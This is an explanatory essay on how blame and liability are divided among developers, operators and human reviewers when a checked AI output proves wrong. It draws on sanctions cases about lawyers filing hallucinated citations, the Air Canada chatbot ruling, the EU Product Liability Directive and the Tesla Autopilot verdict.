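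In the second version, the developer has disclosed the weakness and advises users to look for a letter from the employer. The letter is in the file, but the office allows only 40 seconds per draft. The caseworker can open this letter, but she has no sign that this is the draft to spend her time on. The managers who knew about the warning and set the pace deserve the blame. The caseworker's one real option is to report that she cannot check the drafts properly. If she did so and her managers ignored her, it is hard to see what more she owed the claimant. If she has signed thousands of unread drafts without reporting the problem, she bears some blame, though less than the people who made her choose between staying silent and getting into trouble.

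In the third version, the developer has disclosed the weakness, the caseworker has eight minutes, and the draft carries the notice "possible severance pay: see employer's letter". According to the log, she approved the draft after 20 seconds without opening the letter and entered "checked against file" as her reason. She could change the result, the information was one click away, and no one was rushing her. Not knowing what the letter said doesn't excuse her, because she chose not to look. Before the office blames her, it should still ask whether she was ill or exhausted, and whether her colleagues do the same. If 20 of the 25 caseworkers ignore such notices, perhaps because most of the notices are false alarms, she was still careless, but the office's check is also faulty.

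| | Developer hid the weakness | Operator allowed 40 seconds | Reviewer ignored the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected task | Disclosing or fixing the weakness | Providing time for the check | Reading the letter |
| Explanation to the claimant | Operator, with information from the developer | Operator | Operator, with the reviewer's account |
| Blame | Those at the developer who withheld the test result | Managers who set the pace | Reviewer |
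| Compensation | Operator first, which then recovers the money from the developer | Operator | Operator |

Whoever is to blame, the claimant turns to the office for an explanation and for her money. These entries describe a fair division of responsibility, and the law may allocate the cost differently. Even in the third version, there is a good argument against making the caseworker pay. An average caseworker misses about six errors a month, and if each cost a family 2,000 euros, she would owe 12,000 euros a month for ordinary mistakes. Few people would take a job with that risk, and those who did would approve whatever looked safest for themselves. The office can spread such losses over 10,000 decisions a month and discipline careless staff in other ways.

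Real cases often combine these versions. Suppose the developer hid the weakness, but the employer's letter was in the file and the caseworker had time to read it but didn't. Either of them could have prevented the refusal. Neither can use the other's failure as an excuse, because the developer didn't know there would be an unread letter and the caseworker hadn't heard of the weakness. Both deserve blame for their own conduct, and only the 2,000 euros have to be split between them.

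## Who is held liable when a checked output turns out wrong

When the developer and the caseworker could both have prevented a wrongful refusal, somebody still has to pay the family's 2,000 euros. Few courts have decided a case like this. Most judgments about people who failed to check an AI output concern lawyers who filed documents with invented citations. Judges can impose penalties, called *sanctions*, on these lawyers for breaching their duties to the court, even if nobody lost money. Compensation is harder to obtain because the injured person must show that the law covers that kind of loss and, usually, that somebody's carelessness caused it.

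### Lawyers who signed without checking

In the leading English case, Frederick Ayinde asked a court to make the London Borough of Haringey house him while it reviewed its decision on his homelessness. His barrister, Sarah Forey, who was still in training, signed a statement of his case citing five judgments that do not exist. Legal Futures' *Judge condemns lawyers who produced “fake citations” to court* reports that the first judge ordered Forey and the law centre representing Ayinde to pay £2,000 each, and had his judgment sent to their regulators.

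In *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey*, Sharp (2025) held for a court of two senior judges that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, whether they did the research themselves or rely on someone else's. She compared this to a lawyer's responsibility for a trainee's work. The court found that Forey's conduct could justify contempt of court proceedings, but it did not start them, partly because Forey was very junior and there were questions about her supervision. Forey denied having used AI.

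The clearest US ruling on when the breach occurs is the Ninth Circuit's *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), which held that a lawyer breaks the rules by signing and filing a false citation, whether it came from a machine or a person. Mike Singh Sethi, a lawyer at a Californian immigration firm, had signed a brief for three asylum seekers that cited two nonexistent cases and put invented quotations into real ones. The firm had unlicensed law graduates write its legal arguments, and its lawyers did not normally check their citations. The firm said it prohibited AI. The court did not excuse Sethi for leaving the checking to subordinates or for not knowing that they used AI. It ordered him and his colleague William Rounds to pay $2,500 each and suspended both from practising before it for six months. Their clients had already won, and the government's lawyers had not pointed out the invented cases.

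In *Del Biaggio v. Bansen*, which a California appeals court decided in July 2026, a lawyer had used AI to add quotations to a brief during breaks in another trial. He asked his paralegal to verify them, but she thought he had already done so. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI-Generated Briefing Must Be Cite-Checked by Lawyer, Not Just a Paralegal* quotes the court as saying that the plan would have been inappropriate even if it had worked, because a lawyer has to read the cases the argument relies on. His lack of time made leaving the task to her worse. The court also thought he should have been suspicious when AI supplied quotations that made exactly his point, since he had found none when he researched the issue earlier. He had to pay $1,500.

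In the Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd*, the lawyer who signed the brief was a senior partner who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, according to Legal 500's *Law Firm Escapes Sanctions By Having Clear Policy For Use Of AI* (2026). He was testing an AI tool that the firm had not approved for general use. He used it to draft and shorten arguments, left the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and filed the brief without checking the authorities himself. When the other side pointed out the errors, he removed the quotation marks from the invented quotations but kept the false descriptions of the cases. In her order of 1 July, *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), the judge called the duty to make a reasonable inquiry "nondelegable". In November, she fined him $2,500, which he has to pay personally.

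### Candour and the firm's share

Penalties depend heavily on what lawyers do after someone discovers the error. Rounds told the Ninth Circuit three times that nobody had used AI, then conceded within minutes that it was possible. The court said that an open admission and an apology might have led to lesser sanctions. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, which Duane Morris describes, another federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 after the lawyer failed to verify an AI-written brief and was not forthcoming about it. A Canadian lawyer who promptly withdrew two invented cases in *Zhang v. Chen* fared better. The court made her bear the extra costs she had caused but declined to award the higher "special costs" against her, according to Blomfield's *Judicial Responses to AI-Generated Fabrications in Legal Practice*.

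Firms can be liable alongside the person who signed. Under Delaware's rule, a firm must share responsibility for its partners' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional. The firm in *Leiske* had barred unapproved AI tools in 2023, adopted a policy in July 2025 that required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and trained more than 200 employees. The judge concluded the firm should not suffer because one lawyer had bypassed these controls.

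In *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority*, the court sanctioned a firm even though its policy required lawyers to review AI output "meticulously". Mondaq's *AI Court Filing Sanctions* reports that the Illinois court fined the firm $50,000 in December 2025 and the lawyer who had used ChatGPT another $10,000. The drafting lawyer expected other partners to review her work, and the lead lawyer did not regard reading the cases as part of his final review. He then insisted that only one citation was false, while the other side found fourteen cases that did not support the statements citing them. The judge punished the misleading account of the errors most severely. The two decisions suggest that a firm needs evidence of training and working controls, and must tell the court the full extent of the problem. They come from different courts with different rules, so no firm can be sure that a good policy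 will protect it.

Judges have also sanctioned some signers of a document while sparing others. In *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, Keckley (2026) describes a Delaware federal case in which three lawyers broke professional rules but the judge sanctioned only two. The third, the local lawyer, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors anyway. This is one of the few decisions in which a reviewer's lack of time seems to have helped him, although his candour may have mattered more.

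### How many filings contain invented citations

The most widely used count comes from a database that the lawyer Damien Charlotin has kept since 2023. It listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026). A few months earlier, The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reported 1,600 cases from 35 countries, including 173 from Canada, 74 from Australia and 59 from Britain.

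Much of the growth came early in 2026. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports from the same database that American courts dealt with 574 such cases in the first half of the year, more than the 526 in all of 2025. But Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports that the worldwide number of new cases fell in the second and third quarters. The figures are compatible because the total keeps rising as long as there are any new cases. The fall could mean that people check more carefully, or that invented cases have become rarer while subtler errors go unnoticed.

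Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, generally includes only cases in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, so it leaves out false citations that nobody noticed. It also doesn't show how many filings people prepared with AI, so nobody can calculate an error rate from it. Not all the cases concern professionals. In an analysis that Legal Reader cites, 60% of the American cases involved people without a lawyer. Of the 3,609 errors in that analysis, 53% were invented cases, 26% were misdescriptions of real cases and 20% were false quotations.

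### Does the lawyers' rule suit other reviewers?

Courts have good reasons to be strict with lawyers. A judge has to be able to rely on a citation without looking it up, and the lawyer who signs can remove almost all doubt by reading the source. Lawyers also usually decide whether to use AI, and they can ask the court for more time or refuse to sign. When the lawyer in *Del Biaggio* said he had been too busy, the court could reply that he had created the problem himself.

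A caseworker in the benefits office has much less choice. The office chose the system, sends her 20 drafts a day and decides how long she may spend on each. Some errors concern facts that aren't in any document she could read. Even if she gave every draft the full eight-minute check, a rule that punished her for every error she signed would punish her about six times a month. A reviewer may also have had only a short course on the software, whereas lawyers study for years to do what the courts expect of them.

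Ordinary negligence law fits her situation better. The test is whether she took the care a competent person in her position would have taken, so a mistake a careful colleague could also have made may not be negligent. This standard can change as technology does. Steptoe reports that a British legal taskforce has warned lawyers that they might also become liable for declining to use AI. If a checking tool became normal in benefits offices, an office that refused to buy one might have to explain why.

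Courts' handling of their own errors is another useful comparison, because judges, like caseworkers, sign decisions for a public body. In Mississippi, a law clerk used AI to draft an order that cited a nonexistent decision and statements by fictitious people. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that the appeals court cancelled the injunction in October 2026 and gave the case to another judge. This dealt with the harm to the parties without making anyone pay. A benefits office could similarly withdraw the refusal and have a different caseworker decide the claim, while still disciplining someone who never opened the file. The lawyers' duty to report an error as soon as they discover it would also work well there.

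### Operators that relied on a wrong output

An operator usually can't avoid liability by blaming its software. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying his ticket. Another page on the site correctly said that the airline did not grant the reduction after travel. Air Canada refused to pay and argued that it was not liable for information from a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It held that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure its information was accurate, and that a customer had no reason to check one page against another. Moffatt received about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and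 fees.

The decision does not bind other courts, and no employee had checked the chatbot's answer. But the airline would normally have been liable even if an employee had carelessly approved the answer, because employers are liable for the negligence of their staff at work (*vicarious liability*). The solicitor Blomfield expects courts to treat an AI output as the operator's own unless a person has properly verified it, and argues that approval under time pressure will not break the chain of causation between the output and the harm. He acknowledges the objection that an operator may have little control over a complicated system bought from someone else. His prediction concerns business decisions under English law, where no court has yet settled the point.

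Sometimes the parties settle liability under their contract. In 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte delivered a report to the Australian government, for about 440,000 Australian dollars, on an automated system that penalises welfare recipients. A university researcher found that the report contained references to works that do not exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte published a corrected version that disclosed the use of a language model, and agreed to repay the final instalment. The department said that the recommendations had not changed. The refund compensated the client for poor work, but no court ruled on who should have caught the errors. The refund also would not have helped anyone who had lost money because of a wrong recommendation.

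Whether the family in the benefits office example can recover its 2,000 euros depends on national law. In Germany, the state is liable if an official negligently breaches a duty towards a citizen, and it can reclaim the money from the official only if the official acted intentionally or with gross negligence. A caseworker who overlooked a letter would therefore usually pay nothing. The authority can also be at fault for how it organises work, for example by giving caseworkers 40 seconds per draft.

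The family may also have a claim under Article 82 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which lets people claim compensation for damage caused by a breach of the regulation. The organisation responsible for the data escapes liability only if it proves that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage. The family could use Article 82 if the office's check was so superficial that the refusal counted as solely automated, and no law allowed that. If the caseworker had checked the draft properly, the family probably could not use Article 82 and would have to prove negligence.

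### Developers and the new Product Liability Directive

Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), an injured person can claim compensation from a manufacturer without showing that it was careless. They must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. The directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product and its developers as manufacturers. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, which did not clearly cover software.

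Member states have until the same date to change their laws. The German cabinet approved a bill for this in December 2025. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there cannot sue a company under the directive, because directives do not create obligations between private parties. National courts can interpret existing law in line with the directive, but only as far as the wording of that law allows.

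The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property that isn't used exclusively for professional purposes. It also covers the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used for professional purposes at all. It doesn't cover purely financial loss or discrimination on its own, so the family's debt and late rent are outside its scope, even if the developer hid a serious fault. If the developer concealed the weakness and both the caseworker and the office took proper care, the family may have no one to hold liable. It has no contract with the developer, so it would probably have to show that the developer caused the loss intentionally, which is difficult.

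A patient has better prospects. Suppose that software for reading scans misses a tumour, the radiologist who checks the result also misses it, and the patient suffers injuries worth 100,000 euros in damages. The court first has to decide whether the software is defective, meaning that it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. One missed tumour doesn't prove a defect, because no system finds them all. The court would consider how the developer presented the software, what use the developer could reasonably foresee, how the software learns, and which safety rules apply. The directive's introductory text says that foreseeable use can include some misuse, such as when a machine operator loses concentration. A lawyer could therefore argue that a developer has to expect radiologists to trust its software too much.

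Under the same text, warnings do not make an otherwise defective product safe. A developer cannot escape liability just by writing "a doctor must verify every result" in the manual, though courts still consider the instructions when deciding whether the product is defective. The court presumes a defect if the developer withholds evidence it was ordered to disclose, or if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. A missing oversight function could trigger this presumption once the AI Act's requirements apply.

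Under Article 13, a developer's liability is not reduced when a third party's act or omission contributed to the damage. If the defect and the radiologist's mistake together caused the injury, the developer therefore owes the patient the full 100,000 euros and can then try to recover part of it from the hospital under national law. Only the patient's own fault can reduce the claim. Patients do not have to work out who was more to blame, but they still have to prove that the defect was a cause, so the developer owes nothing if the software marked the tumour correctly and the radiologist dismissed it.

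Developers of text generators could also defend themselves by arguing that a false sentence about a drug dose is only information. In the *Krone* case of 2021, a newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The EU Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the harm came from incorrect information. The new directive also excludes information as such. An injured patient could reply that the defect lies in the software that generated the sentence. The patient seems to have the better argument where software produces advice for a particular person, but a court has to confirm this.

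In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have helped injured people obtain evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed a causal link between a party's fault and the system's output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The withdrawal matters less for checked outputs, because the proposal's introductory text excluded cases in which the system only gave information or advice and a person then made an assessment and acted on it. The family from the benefits office would therefore probably not have gained much from the proposal. The Commission reasoned that an injured person could trace the harm to a human decision in the usual way, but this overlooks how much the advice may have influenced the decision.

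In the United States, *Mobley v. Workday* tests whether a developer can be liable for discrimination when employers make the final decisions. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and received no offers. One rejection arrived at night, less than an hour after he applied. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let his claim proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because he alleged that its software recommended some applicants and rejected others instead of merely applying the employers' criteria. In May 2025, the judge allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim. Neither ruling decides whether the software discriminated. If Workday could prove that recruiters examined each application independently, it would have a stronger argument that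 employers had not handed the decision to its software.

### How contracts and insurance move the loss

Developers usually try to pass the risk on. OpenAI's terms of use of December 2024, for example, told users to evaluate the accuracy of outputs and to use human review as appropriate. Such a warning can help a developer defend a claim by a customer who relied on an unchecked answer. The Product Liability Directive makes any contractual exclusion ineffective against an injured patient. More generally, a contract between the developer and the benefits office cannot take away the rights of the claimant, who never agreed to it.

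A *confirmation clause* goes further than a disclaimer because the office using the AI promises that a qualified person will review and approve every output. If the office then allows 40 seconds per draft, the developer can argue that the office broke the contract and refuse to share the loss. The office should promise only a check that its records can prove, because the developer can use the same records against it.

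An *indemnity* is a promise to reimburse someone else's loss. Suppose the developer promises to indemnify the office for faults that it knew about and concealed, up to 100,000 euros a year. The hidden weakness in reading severance pay causes six wrongful refusals a month, or 72 a year. If each costs a family 2,000 euros and the office compensates them all, it pays 144,000 euros and can recover 100,000. It bears the other 44,000 euros, although the developer was to blame. If the developer goes bankrupt, the office may recover little or nothing. The law may also refuse to enforce a cap where the developer acted deliberately, in which case the office could recover more than 100,000 euros.

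Whether insurance covers what remains depends on the policy. Professional liability policies generally pay for careless mistakes, but many were written before insurers considered language models. Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording to American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. By contrast, the company Armilla began offering cover through the Lloyd's insurance market in 2025 for losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. An operator therefore needs to check whether its policy covers a wrong output, a careless review, or both. Insurance is also unlikely to help a lawyer fined for careless citations, since the fine in *Leiske* was personal and many policies exclude penalties.

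### Has a court divided fault between a reviewer and the others?

In the lawyers' cases, courts divided penalties between people and firms, but they did not divide an injured person's loss between the reviewer, the operator and the developer. No court appears to have divided a loss that way when a person had checked the document or decision before it was used. The closest example concerns a person supervising a car in real time.

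In 2019, a driver in Florida was using Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to watch the road. He bent down to look for his phone, and the car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides and seriously injuring her companion. In August 2025, the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, with Tesla responsible for about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla has contested the verdict.

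The jury held the supervisor mainly responsible but did not accept that his inattention excused the developer. The same percentages would not apply to a caseworker, who did not choose the system and may have had only seconds to read each draft. How much the manufacturer owes the victims also depends on where they sue. Under Florida's rules, Tesla owes only its third of the compensation, so the victims have to seek the rest from the driver. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer in the same position would owe them the full 129 million and would have to recover the driver's share itself.
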